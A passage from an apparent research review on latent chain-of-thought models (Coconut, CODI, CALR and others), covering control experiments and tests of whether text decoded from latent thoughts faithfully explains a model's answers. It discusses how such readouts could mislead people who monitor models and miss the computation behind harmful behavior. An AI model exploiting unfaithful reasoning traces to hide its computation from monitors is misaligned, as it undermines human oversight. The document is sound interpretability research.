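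Their most important control uses fixed thought tokens. It has the same format and training stages as Coconut, but it replaces Coconut's latent thoughts with learned tokens that are the same for every question. It has extra positions in which to compute but no recurrence, so no thought becomes the input for the next.

Another control keeps Coconut's recurrence but disturbs its curriculum, the order in which it learns to replace written steps. At each training step, the model has a 30% chance of practicing a stage other than the scheduled one. The team also examined GPT-2 without training on the task and GPT-2 trained to write its steps. Neither had learned to use latent thoughts, but the researchers inserted thought positions to see what the readouts would show.

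#### The search pattern on category puzzles

Aswal and colleagues tested whether the thoughts carry out a search by repeating Hao and colleagues' method across the ProsQA test set. They stopped the model after some number of thoughts, made it continue with the word "Every", and calculated the probability of each category at the matching distance from the start. If the thoughts do carry out a search, the model should assign increasing probability to categories that lead to the answer. The table shows how often the model's top-ranked category led to the answer.

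| Model (all based on GPT-2) | 1 thought | 2 thoughts | 3 thoughts | 4 thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 65% | 63% | 85% | 93% |
| Fixed thought tokens | 65% | 72% | 89% | 97% |
| Coconut, changed curriculum | 91% | 89% | 87% | 71% |
| CODI | 64% | 51% | 67% | 79% |
| Trained to write steps | 84% | 71% | 65% | 70% |
| No task training | 69% | 56% | 51% | 58% |

The model with fixed tokens reproduces Coconut's pattern at least as clearly as Coconut does. Its uncertainty also falls similarly, from 0.51 after one thought to 0.13 after four, compared with 0.47 and 0.14 for Coconut (1 means that all candidates are equally likely). The changed curriculum reverses the pattern, so that model does best after one thought and gets worse after that. Yet all three models solve nearly all the puzzles, with accuracies of 98.0% for Coconut, 95.4% for fixed tokens and 96.0% for the changed curriculum.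 A model can evidently do well on ProsQA without the pattern that supposedly explains Coconut's success.

In the bottom row, Coconut's 65% after one thought is no better than the 69% for GPT-2 with no training on the task. The combined probability Coconut gave the candidates at that point averaged 0.00 to two decimal places, whereas a single category had 0.33 in Hao and colleagues' example.

When the team repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, the fixed-token model again matched Coconut closely, but the changed curriculum no longer reversed the pattern. The evidence that the pattern doesn't require recurrence is therefore stronger than the evidence that the curriculum controls its direction.

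#### Intermediate results in arithmetic

For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues applied vocabulary projection at seven positions and counted a hit whenever the decoded tokens included an intermediate result from the gold trace.

| Model | GPT-2: hits | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama: hits | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Fixed thought tokens | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
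| Coconut, changed curriculum | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |
| Trained to write steps | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| No task training | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |

A high hit rate is a poor guide to how well a model reasons. On GPT-2, the fixed-token model had the most readable results but the lowest accuracy of any model trained on the task. On Llama, Coconut with the changed curriculum was the most accurate of the models with thought tokens, but its thoughts were less readable than those of Llama without task training. This Coconut model may do most of its arithmetic while processing the question, since it hardly needed its thoughts to answer.

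The controls also weaken the more specific claim that CODI alternates between storing values and computing with them. Earlier researchers inferred this from its hit rate on GPT-2, which alternates between more than 70% and less than 1% from one position to the next. But a GPT-2 model trained only to write its steps shows a milder alternation, with rates of 52%, 7%, 41% and 10% at the first four positions. Aswal and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on written solutions or the readout method itself could cause the pattern. On Llama, even CODI's hit rate does not alternate regularly.

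Finally, Aswal and colleagues checked whether the first thought held the first result, the second thought the second result, and so on. For CODI on GPT-2, the match rate fell from 64% at the first position to 15% at the third and 3% at the fifth. It also fell steeply in the other trained models. They take this as evidence against an ordered scratchpad.

This test is too strict to support that conclusion. CODI often puts its second result at the third position, as in the problem about Terry's yogurts, so its results can be in order and still fail the test. Many problems also have too few steps for the later positions to match anything, and the narrow margins of error at those positions suggest that the researchers counted these problems as failures. The falling figures support only the weaker claim that a thought's position isn't a step number.

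Attention was a poor guide here too. On the category puzzles, the two GPT-2 models without latent training gave substantial attention to the inserted thought positions as they began to answer, while Coconut and CODI gave little to theirs.

### What the controls rule out

Aswal and colleagues reproduced the patterns in models they trained themselves, but the controls undermine the explanation of where the patterns come from. On the puzzles, Coconut shows the same pattern as the fixed-token model, which has the same curriculum but no recurrence. We therefore can't credit that pattern to recurrence, or use it as evidence that feeding thoughts back lets a model search. Similarly, the readable results in arithmetic are not evidence for anything special about CODI's training method.

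The experiment shows only that recurrence isn't necessary for the pattern. Recurrence could still help produce it in Coconut while something else produces it in the control. But both models went through the same training stages, so their shared curriculum is the simpler explanation.

The fixed-token model may also be reasoning latently. Its hidden states vary with the question, can draw on one another through attention, and pass through every layer before the model answers. Aichberger and Hochreiter's Reasoning in Memory uses much the same arrangement and presents it as latent reasoning. Finding intermediate results in such a model means that a model can produce them without feeding its thoughts back in, not that the results are an illusion.

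The controls also don't show that the decoded steps are false. Suppose Coconut and the fixed-token model both yield 40 for the time Carmen spent on sudokus. Both may have calculated 5×8 and used the result. The comparison shows that recurrence wasn't needed to get 40, but not what either model did with that value. Cywinski and colleagues' replacement experiments address that question more directly, since CODI's answers sometimes followed a substituted value.

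The objection is therefore much stronger against Hao and colleagues than against Dilgren and Wiegreffe. Hao and colleagues credited Coconut's continuous thoughts with a breadth-first search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's main claim is that these models mostly follow ordinary solutions, which could be true whether or not recurrence is responsible.

### The reply from those who read latent steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, but they still have grounds for taking the traces seriously.

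Their search rarely finds a random trace, so chance is an unlikely explanation for most of its matches. Much like Hewitt and Liang's control task, this comparison tests whether the method is flexible enough to find anything. But it doesn't answer Aswal and colleagues, who kept the correct solution and changed the model. A search that almost never finds random traces might still find just as many correct ones in the fixed-token control.

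Their second argument is that the readouts change correctly when the question changes. Vocabulary projection can't multiply, so if an edit to Carmen's problem correctly changes the readout, the model must have done the multiplication. This is a good answer to the dead-salmon objection that a probe might do the computation itself, but it leaves open whether the model uses the result. Ouali and colleagues agree that recovering a whole trace doesn't show that the answer follows it.

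The third argument is practical. Dilgren and Wiegreffe hope that decoded traces will help people monitor models, as written chains of thought have. A trace can be a useful hypothesis before anyone has confirmed it. For instance, the apparent mistake in Bailey's savings problem gives a researcher something specific to test.

Relying on such hypotheses to monitor a model is riskier. Aswal and colleagues warn that people may watch readable features and miss the computation behind harmful behavior. They cite a J-lens study in which the readouts suggested a strategy, but the corresponding directions in the model did not causally support it. Part of a decoded trace, such as the multiplication sign in 5×8=40, may come from the decoding method, whereas a monitor reading a written chain of thought can at least see text that the model produced and could draw on later.

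Researchers can test whether a trace is useful without settling whether it is faithful, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a test of usefulness without a baseline can also produce false positives. For example, to show that a missing trace is a useful warning of a wrong answer, Dilgren and Wiegreffe would have to compare it with a warning that is easier to compute, such as a low probability for the model's chosen answer.

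## Does the answer depend on the latent steps?

Text decoded from a model's latent steps can't explain its answer unless the answer depends on those steps, however readable or correct the text is. We therefore need to know whether the answer depends on them before we ask whether a decoded explanation is right. Even if it does, the explanation may not be faithful, because the answer could depend on something in the latent steps that the decoder leaves out.

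### Stopping the thoughts early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe made models answer after zero to five latent thoughts instead of the usual six, and measured how much of its reasoning a model needed before its answer stopped changing. For comparison, they removed whole steps from the reasoning of models that write it out. Besides arithmetic and ProsQA, they used PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions about invented categories, which has fewer misleading paths than ProsQA.

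| Base model | Type of reasoning | Arithmetic | ProsQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Written | 99.3% | 97.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 69.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 53.6% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written | 90.6% | 74.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 37.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On the two logic sets, the latent models rarely needed even one thought, while the models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of theirs. The thoughts could have made a model more confident without changing its answer, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tracked the probability of the final answer. That probability averaged close to 1 on the logic questions, regardless of the number of thoughts. Replacing each thought with the average thought for its position changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

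These results undercut Hao and colleagues' evidence that Coconut performs a search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe believe the model would already have given its final answer if Hao and colleagues had made it answer after one or two thoughts instead of continuing in words. Hao and colleagues also reported that the first thought usually puts most of its probability on one category, but they did not say which. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, that category is the model's final answer.

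On arithmetic, all the models needed some of their thoughts, though Coconut on Llama needed less than a quarter of them. The measure compares each model with itself, so a model can also score low because it settles early on a wrong answer.

### Thoughts or training?

If latent steps aren't necessary for logic questions, it's unclear why latent models do better than models trained to answer directly. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments on ProsQA, GPT-2 trained with Coconut scored 98.0%, while a direct-answer model scored 76.0%. But the Coconut model was also trained on written solutions, and the direct-answer model was not.

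To distinguish between the two explanations, they trained each network to answer in three modes: directly, after writing out the steps, or after latent thoughts. Cywinski and colleagues had used the same design for arithmetic. Each network learned all three modes from the same problems and solutions, with markers indicating which mode to use.

The advantage of latent thoughts on logic questions almost disappeared. The GPT-2 network trained with Coconut's method answered 94.2% of ProsQA questions correctly both with and without latent thoughts. The Llama version scored 99.8% both ways, compared with 87.8% for a Llama model trained only to answer directly. With CODI's method, scores with and without latent thoughts differed by no more than 0.4 points on either logic set. The better scores seem to come from training on the solutions, not from computation in the latent thoughts. *The Weight of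 Silence* (2026) makes a similar case for chess, crediting a model's weights more than a scratchpad of latent thoughts.

The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. CODI on GPT-2 scored 5.9 points higher with latent thoughts than without them, but the difference was less than 3 points for the other three networks, two of which did better answering directly. Yet in the early-stopping test, ordinary arithmetic models depended on some of their latent thoughts.

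The two findings are compatible, because three-mode training rewards a network for answering without latent thoughts and may teach it to ignore them. The training also seems to weaken latent reasoning, since Coconut's latent mode on GPT-2 then scored 22.1% on arithmetic, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary Coconut model. The experiment shows that a network can learn to answer without latent thoughts, but not that an ordinary Coconut or CODI model does arithmetic without them.

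### Deleting the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues deleted all the latent thoughts from trained models and their matched controls. On the category puzzles, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8% for Coconut on GPT-2 and stayed at 80.0% for CODI. Accuracy on arithmetic changed much more.

| Model | GPT-2: with thoughts | GPT-2: without | Llama: with thoughts | Llama: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
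| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 44.6% | 23.5% |
| Fixed thought tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Coconut, changed curriculum | 30.8% | 39.1% | 51.7% | 49.4% |

The GPT-2 model with the changed curriculum did better when the researchers deleted its thoughts. This may be because it wrote out its steps instead, rather than because the thoughts had been interfering. The changed curriculum kept returning it at random to other stages, including the one with no thoughts, so it may have kept its tendency to write out equations. Its 39.1% without thoughts is close to the 41.9% of GPT-2 trained to write out its steps, and the Llama version's 49.4% is not far from the corresponding 53.3%. Reading the models' outputs would show whether this happened. If it did, deletion replaced latent reasoning with written reasoning, and the scores are weak evidence of what the thoughts had contributed.

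Li and colleagues also counted how often the final answer changed when they replaced a single thought with zeros. On GSM8k, this changed the answer to roughly 10% to 20% of problems, or more, for several models. On CommonsenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10% of answers. These figures count any changed answer, including a wrong one that became right, so they don't measure lost accuracy.

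The effect depended on which thought Li and colleagues erased, and in several cases it peaked in the middle of the sequence. It was generally larger for Coconut than for CODI on the same base model, and smaller for stronger base models. Because a vector of zeros is an unusual input, they also tried replacing CODI's thoughts with averages and random noise. The same thoughts had the largest effects, though weaker disturbances changed fewer answers. Chang and colleagues also edited thoughts and, according to Aswal and colleagues' summary, identified the early ones as "structured and steerable causal hubs".

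A model can depend heavily on its thoughts as a group yet be little affected when one is erased. If someone erased the thought holding 24 in Walt's problem, the model could multiply 4 by 6 again in a later thought, because the question would still say that Walt walked 4 miles and then six times as far.

### Needing a thought without needing its content

A model may need vectors in its latent positions without needing them to be about the current problem. Replacing the vectors can show whether this is so, but deleting them can't. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on two systems that learn from images of written solutions. Render-of-Thought produces 32 continuous vectors, which training aligns with features of those images, and Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR) produces codes from a fixed list.

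They kept the question and changed only the latent input on 300 GSM8k test problems. They also removed the question and kept the original latent input, and ran the same tests on their own system, Continuous Anchored Latent Reasoning (CALR). The table shows accuracy.

| Input to the answering stage | Render-of-Thought | DLR | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 43.0% | 53.0% | 64.3% |
| Thoughts from another problem | 42.0% | 53.0% | 1.4% |
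| The same thoughts for every problem | 43.0% | 53.0% | 1.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.0% | 52.0% | 1.7% |
| No thoughts | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| No question | 2.0% | 1.0% | 61.9% |

Render-of-Thought almost always fails without its latent thoughts, but thoughts from a different problem work nearly as well as its own. The thoughts therefore seem to act as a signal to start answering. When Wei and colleagues decoded them, they recovered only 1% of the arithmetic steps in the reference solutions. A deletion test alone would have suggested that the model used its thoughts to reason.

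DLR's codes contain information about the problem. The decoded text included 53% of the arithmetic steps in the reference solution, compared with 13% when Wei and colleagues checked it against the solution to another problem. But the model hardly used the codes to answer. When given codes from another problem, it gave the same answer 93% of the time, whether or not that answer was correct.

This matters for any method presented as having readable codes. Someone could decode DLR's codes, find many correct steps, and reasonably think those steps showed how the model reached its answer, but in the version that Wei and colleagues tested, they were a by-product. This could also explain why, in the lemon-tree problem described earlier, DLR answered correctly even though its decoded text contained an irrelevant calculation.

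Wei and colleagues trace the problem to a common training setup. One part of the loss trains the latent thoughts to resemble a solution or decode into one, while another rewards the correct answer. If the model can see the question when it answers, it can satisfy both parts without using the thoughts to reach its answer. SELR's training also has this form.

The evidence against DLR is limited. Wei and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, trained their own copy of DLR and tested only the supervised stage. The reinforcement learning that follows might change how the model uses its codes. The finding about Render-of-Thought also comes from a single system, though they used the released model.

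CALR's results show that designers can train a model to depend on its thoughts. During training, a frozen reader has to produce both the answer and the written solution from the thoughts alone. In some training examples, the model's own answering stage also has to work without seeing the question. The finished model can see the question, but it almost always fails when given another problem's thoughts.

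#### Applying the distinction to Coconut and CODI

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether Coconut and CODI need problem-specific content in their latent thoughts to do arithmetic. They replaced the thoughts with average thoughts, which fill the same positions but contain almost nothing about the current problem. The table compares the accuracy lost in this test with the accuracy lost when Aswal and colleagues deleted the thoughts.

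| Model | Points lost with no thoughts | Points lost with average thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2 | 28.0 | 26.0 |
| CODI on GPT-2 | 16.2 | 31.5 |
| Coconut on Llama | 21.1 | 5.8 |
| CODI on Llama | 21.1 | 25.0 |

The two groups used separately trained models, so small differences don't mean much. But Coconut on GPT-2 loses about as much either way, which suggests that it depends on the content of its thoughts. Coconut on Llama loses far less with averages, so it looks more like Render-of-Thought, which mostly depends on having something in those positions. Decoded text would therefore be a poor explanation of most of Coconut's answers on Llama, which fits the low share of verified traces that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found for this model.

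CODI performs worse when its thoughts are replaced with average ones than when they are deleted, especially on GPT-2. Apparently it relies on the question when the thoughts are missing but is misled by uninformative ones. This is evidence that CODI normally uses the content of its thoughts, and that deleting them understates how much it does so.

### Tracing influence to positions and directions

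Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing to find out which positions carry the information that determines the answer. The procedure has three runs:

1. Run the model on a question and save its internal states.
2. Run it on a partner question that has a different answer.
3. Run it on the partner question again, but overwrite the states at chosen positions with those saved from the first question.

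They then calculated how far the third run had moved back toward the first answer:

recovery = 1 − (difference between runs 3 and 1) / (difference between runs 2 and 1)

Each difference is the KL divergence between the two runs' word probabilities, averaged over the answer. A recovery of 1 means the inserted states fully restored the first answer, 0 means they had no effect, and a negative value means they moved the model further from that answer. For example, if the first question is Walt's, the partner question's answer is 20, and inserting the latent states from Walt's question makes the model answer 13, then those states contain enough information to override the partner question.

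On the category puzzles, inserting the thoughts did almost nothing to restore the answer, while inserting the states at the question's words restored it well. In arithmetic on GPT-2, inserting a single thought had a small effect, but inserting all of them together gave the best recovery for both Coconut and CODI. On Llama, inserting them all worked for CODI but had a negligible effect for Coconut, which matches the result of the test using average thoughts.

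Aswal and colleagues also looked for the parts of a thought that affect the answer. For each thought, they calculated the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change would affect the model's error most. They combined the gradients from many problems and kept enough of the main directions to account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. Of the 768 dimensions in a GPT-2 thought, this left an average of 127 for Coconut and 36 for CODI on arithmetic, and 12 for Coconut and 33 for CODI on the puzzles.

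Removing these directions lowered arithmetic accuracy in every model, while removing the same number of random directions barely changed it. A decoder could therefore recover plenty of information from the other directions in a thought, even though that information has little effect on the answer. Showing that a readable number lies in the influential directions would make a readout more convincing. Aswal and colleagues similarly suggest testing whether these directions can be described in the J-lens's vocabulary.

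On the puzzles, removing the influential directions didn't lower accuracy, but amplifying them changed the answers of Coconut and the fixed-token model on GPT-2 significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a model's thoughts influence its answers to varying degrees, rather than simply being used or ignored.

The arithmetic results support this conclusion better than the puzzle results do. In Coconut's thoughts about the puzzles, the influential part makes up less than 3% of the vector's length. Amplified 100 times, the highest level tested, it becomes more than twice as long as the whole original thought. The model never receives such a vector in normal use. The experiment shows that the thoughts can change the answer, but an explanation of an ordinary answer has to describe what influenced it at normal strength.

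### Backup routes

If a language model still answers correctly without its latent steps, it may never have used them, or it may have switched to another internal circuit when they were removed. Aswal and colleagues point out that both are possible because models often have several circuits that can produce the same behavior. Similarly, someone who uses a calculator to add up a bill may get the same total without it.

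An explanation based on the thoughts could be faithful in the second case, because it would describe what the model did on the original run, even though the model had another way to reach the answer. Requiring the thoughts to be necessary for the answer is therefore too strict.

CODI on GPT-2 probably has such a backup route for many arithmetic problems. Without thoughts, it still answers 25.6% of problems correctly, about three-fifths of its usual 41.8%. If these are mostly problems it also solves with thoughts, deleting the thoughts would make them look irrelevant to most of its correct answers. Accuracy drops more when average thoughts are used instead, which suggests that it would be wrong to conclude they are irrelevant.

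A backup route is a less likely explanation for the category puzzles. With average thoughts in place, nothing is missing that would trigger a switch, yet accuracy hardly changes. In causal tracing, the inserted thoughts conflict with the question, and the model still answers according to the question. The model might use both and always favor the question when they conflict, but then the thoughts still wouldn't determine its answer. The swapped-code results support the same conclusion about DLR.

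Removing latent thoughts can make a model fail simply because the input no longer resembles its training data, as may have happened with Render-of-Thought. A large drop in performance therefore doesn't reliably show that the model was reasoning in those thoughts, just as a small drop doesn't reliably show that it wasn't.

### What would settle the question for a given model

The most informative kind of test replaces a thought with a realistic one that implies a different, predictable answer, as Cywinski and colleagues tried on CODI. A model that ignored the thought would keep its original answer, and a model damaged by the replacement would usually give a wrong answer other than the predicted one.

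Wei and colleagues ran a careful version of this test on CALR, which produces its 32 thoughts in four blocks. They paired each problem with a donor problem that had the same final answer but a different first intermediate result. For Walt's problem, the donor might calculate 5×4=20 and then 20−7=13. If 20 replaces Walt's 24 and the model finishes his problem as before, it should calculate 4+20=24 and then 41−24=17. Neither problem's answer is 17, so the model couldn't get it by copying an answer stored in the donor's thoughts.

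They replaced the original second block with the donor's while the model generated the third and fourth blocks. The reader that produced the answer received the original first two blocks and the new last two. It gave the predicted answer in 75.0% of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80.0% in another. When they changed the second block only in the reader's input, without recomputing the later blocks, the figure was 0.8%. The intermediate result therefore affected the answer through the later blocks.

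They also used donors with the same intermediate result but a different final answer. The model kept its original accuracy of 87.5% on one set and 82.5% on the other, the same as when they put its own block back. This rules out the possibility that any foreign block would disrupt the model.

For Coconut or CODI, researchers would need to run such replacements separately for each task and base model, since Coconut's dependence on its thoughts differs so much between GPT-2 and Llama. They would also need to report the results for each problem. A model that uses its thoughts on only half the problems would look moderately dependent on average, but a decoded explanation could be faithful only for that half.

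## Does the decoded explanation follow what drove the answer?

Even when an answer depends on a latent thought, the text decoded from that thought may describe a part of it that didn't affect the answer. Researchers have four main ways to check for this, but the easier ones rule out very little.

### Four tests on one problem

An invented problem asks how many rolls are left after a baker fills 3 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 6. The reference solution is 3×8=24, 24−6=18. A latent model answers 18, and its decoder prints the same two equations.

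1. **Compare the text with the reference solution.** They match, so the decoder isn't producing nonsense. But a decoder that always prints the standard solution would match too.
2. **Compare the text with the model's answer.** Both end in 18, so the text doesn't contradict the answer. It may still describe a different way of getting there.
3. **Edit the question.** If the baker fills 5 trays, the text should change to 5×8=40, 40−6=34, and the answer to 34. This catches a model whose actual method works only for the original numbers.
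4. **Alter the latent thought.** Leave the question alone and replace the thought that holds 24 with one that holds 25. If the model subtracts 6 from the stored value, it should now answer 19. This catches a model that stores the steps but gets its answer some other way.

Suppose the model actually multiplied the number of trays by the number of rolls sold. The explanation still passes both comparisons, because 3×6 is also 18. It fails when the question changes to 5 trays, because the decoder prints 34 and the model answers 30. Another model might solve the problem properly while reading the question and leave a copy of the steps in its thoughts without using that copy to answer. Editing the question changes both the copy and the answer, so detecting that the copy is unused requires altering the thoughts themselves.

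| | Decoded text ends in | Answer if the model computes 3×6 | Answer if it solves the problem while reading | Answer if it uses the stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 trays instead of 3 | 34 | 30 | 34 | 34 |
| 25 stored instead of 24 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 19 |

A faithful explanation can fail the easiest of these tests, so passing a harder one doesn't guarantee passing the easier ones. For example, a faithful account of the shortcut would be 3×6=18, which doesn't match the reference solution.

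### Matching the reference solution

The similarity scores for SELR and Heima come from the easiest kind of test, as does the finding that FLaRe's decoded text contained every intermediate result, in order, for 49% of GSM8K questions. To check this figure, Ouali and colleagues searched for random values instead and found a full set at most 0.3% of the time. They also inserted six pause positions into a model trained only to answer directly, read those positions through its output layer, and found the correct intermediate results for 3.8% of questions. PCCoT, a relative of CODI that refines all its thoughts together, reached 7.8%.

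The matches are therefore not due to chance, and extra positions alone don't produce them. A model trained on written solutions but without latent feedback would have been a harder comparison, since Aswal and colleagues found many intermediate results in such a model. The reading test is too strict in counting a correct solution by a different route as a miss.

### Agreement with the model's answer

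Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well SELR's decoded text fits the model's own answers to held-out image questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best version averaged 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take this gap as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning.

An unfaithful decoder would produce the same gap. If it always printed the reference solution, its text would agree with the model's answer exactly when that answer was right. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer should contain the mistake and lead to the wrong answer, so explanations should agree with wrong answers about as well as with right ones. Some of the gap could still have another cause, for instance if a model's thoughts are garbled and hard to decode when it fails. But the explanations would still be least helpful on the questions the model got wrong, where someone would need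 them to find the cause of the error.

The scores are hard to interpret. An average of 0.53 could mean that about half of the explanations fully support the answer, or that nearly all support it partly. GPT-4o may also give higher scores to text that looks correct. Scoring text decoded from another question's thoughts would give a useful baseline, because generic text can fit many answers.

On MathVista, a set of math questions about images, the simplest version of SELR scored 0.21 and Heima scored 0.17. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to SELR's single network, but a difference of 0.04 between two low scores is weak evidence for that, especially since the systems differ in many other ways.

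FLaRe allows a cleaner comparison because a program can check whether two numbers match. In one early version, the decoded text reached the right answer on 53.2% of GSM8K questions and the model itself on 47.1%, although both started from the same latent thought. Ouali and colleagues attribute the gap to the decoder's ability to correct a slightly wrong latent code as it writes.

The share of questions with the right text and a wrong answer is probably higher than this 6.1-point gap, because any questions that only the model got right would reduce the gap. The text might still be useful to a developer as a sign that the thought contained most of a solution and the model misread it. But it fails to explain the answer, and part of it may be the decoder's own arithmetic.

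FLaRe's second round of training narrowed the gap between text and answer from 6.0 points to 3.5. The results of altering the thoughts, described below, suggest that the explanations did not become more faithful despite this closer agreement.

### Editing the question

A counterfactual edit can test either the decoded steps, as in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's forward chaining, or the answers. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested the answers throughout training.

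They used the category puzzles of ProsQA. In Tom's puzzle, for example, changing "Every brimpus is a lempus" to "Every brimpus is a scrompus" makes Tom a scrompus instead of a lempus. A search program confirmed for each edited puzzle that the old answer was no longer reachable and the other one was. This gave 405 pairs of puzzles. (In the other 95 test puzzles, no single change would do.) The main measure is

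responsiveness = P(correct after the edit | correct before the edit)

In this version of Coconut on GPT-2, each latent thought replaces one written step, and training removes another written step every five epochs (passes through the training data).

| Epoch | Latent thoughts | Accuracy on original puzzles | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 54% | 79% |
| 10 | 1 | 68% | 72% |
| 15 | 2 | 80% | 68% |
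| 16 | 3 | 84% | 38% |
| 20 | 3 | 91% | 28% |
| 48 | 6 | 97% | 17% |

Accuracy rose almost continuously while the model became much worse at following the edits. By epoch 48, it usually gave a puzzle's original answer even though that answer was now wrong. Someone who examined only the finished model would see a near-perfect score and have no reason to suspect that it had once followed the path more reliably.

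The pattern depends on the training method. A model that wrote out its steps had a responsiveness of 73% at its best checkpoint, although its accuracy was only 76%. CODI never learned to follow the edits, and its responsiveness reached only 4%. A model trained to answer directly was right about 80% of the time with a responsiveness of 0.3%, so it must have relied almost entirely on something the edits didn't change, perhaps a regularity in how the puzzles were generated. On Llama-3.2-1B, Coconut's responsiveness again fell as its accuracy rose, dropping 42 points over two training stages, and CODI's was again low from the start.

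To check whether edits simply confused the model, Jin and colleagues also edited 345 of the puzzles in a way that left the answer unchanged. At epoch 48, Coconut answered 97% of these correctly, compared with 21% when the edit changed the answer. This rules out general confusion, though a model that ignored all edits would show the same contrast.

#### When the loss happens

Responsiveness dropped most sharply when the third step became latent. Most ProsQA puzzles have three or four steps, so many of them no longer had any written reasoning. To test whether the change of stage or just more training caused the drop, the team kept the model at two latent thoughts for six more epochs. Responsiveness stayed between 64% and 69%, then fell to 44% in the first epoch with three latent thoughts. It fell most on puzzles with exactly three steps, from 63% to 25%.

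Edits are harder to verify in arithmetic, so for GSM8K, researchers replaced all of Coconut's thoughts with random vectors of the same length and counted how many answers changed. They trained two models on the same problems, one to choose between two numbers and the other to produce the number itself.

| Task | Answers changed early in training | Answers changed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Category puzzles | 14% | 0% |
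| Arithmetic, two options | 32% | 10% |
| Arithmetic, open answer | 64% | 87% |

The model that had to produce a number came to rely more on its thoughts, while the model that chose between two options came to rely less on them. Offering only two options limits how often noise can change an answer, but it doesn't explain why the figures move in opposite directions. The distractors and the starting models also differed, so the format may not be the only cause. Still, evidence that decoded thoughts explain open answers may not hold for multiple-choice versions of the same problems, which researchers often prefer because they are easy to score.

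#### Changing the training

To keep Coconut responsive, Jin and colleagues restored a training target for each replaced step:

L = −(1/(|T| + m)) · [Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens) + Σ log p(cⱼ | hⱼ)]

The first sum covers the remaining written tokens, T, and is the ordinary Coconut loss. The second sum covers the m steps that latent thoughts have replaced. The hidden state hⱼ becomes thought j, and cⱼ is the first token of the category that step j reaches. In Tom's puzzle, the thought that replaces the step to "brimpus" has to give a high score to that word's first token.

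They also tried replay, which gives each example a 30% chance of returning to an earlier stage where at least one step is still written out. The table shows end-of-training results for models trained with these changes starting at the first latent stage. The last two columns show results for the same models when they use two latent thoughts and write out the remaining steps.

| Training | Accuracy, all latent | Responsiveness, all latent | Accuracy, partly written | Responsiveness, partly written |
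|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Targets for thoughts | 96% | 30% | 85% | 27% |
| Replay | 92% | 9% | 84% | 53% |
| Both | 96% | 28% | 88% | 56% |

Giving the thoughts targets roughly tripled responsiveness and also improved accuracy, so the two don't have to conflict. Replay helped only when the model then wrote some of its steps. These results come from one small model on one task, and even the best fully latent version failed to follow about 70% of the edits.

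That remaining failure would matter for anyone decoding the thoughts. The new targets train the thoughts to be readable through the output layer, so after an edit the thoughts might well spell out the new path. If the model still gave its old answer, the decoded text would show correct reasoning that did not drive that answer. Jin and colleagues measured only the answers, so how often this happens is unknown.

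Following an edit doesn't show that a model used its thoughts, either. The team swapped thoughts between the original and edited versions of each puzzle at epochs 15, 16 and 48. Replacing all the thoughts changed only two of 2,430 answers. At epoch 15, the model still followed about two-thirds of the edits, so it must have picked up the changes mainly from the question and the steps it still wrote.

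### Altering the thought

In the strictest test, researchers replace a thought without changing the question. Li and colleagues write this as do(hₜ ← h̃ₜ), meaning that a new vector h̃ₜ replaces thought hₜ and the model computes all later thoughts from it. Without this recomputation, the later thoughts would still carry the old result.

#### Edits aimed at the answer

Chang and colleagues altered thoughts in three ways and concluded that the thoughts guide the model's reasoning.

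| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Remove all but the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought toward one from a similar problem | 21.5% |
| Nudge an early thought to favor the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Replace all thoughts with another problem's | 2.5% |
| Replace a written chain with another problem's | 95.0% |

The two targeted edits had the largest effects on the latent models, but neither tested a decoded explanation. In one, the researchers rotated a thought vector part of the way toward the last thought from the most similar training problem. In the other, they calculated which small change to the vector would most increase the probability of the correct answer, and applied it. That calculation would find a helpful direction in almost any vector that affects the output, whatever the vector represents. The output moved as the edit was designed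 to move it, but this doesn't show that it follows the decoded content. To test that, the researchers would have had to change a particular decoded value, such as a 24 to a 25, and work out in advance what the new answer should be.

Replacing all the thoughts comes closer to such a test, and the result is unfavorable. The model almost always kept its answer when given another problem's thoughts, but nearly always changed it when given another problem's written chain. Chang and colleagues nevertheless call this "plan transfer", because the replacement moved the output toward the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written chains. If the output can only move toward or away from that answer, 48.3% is about what chance would give.

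The edits also raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.4 to 1.8 points. An edit can do this even if no one knows what the thought meant.

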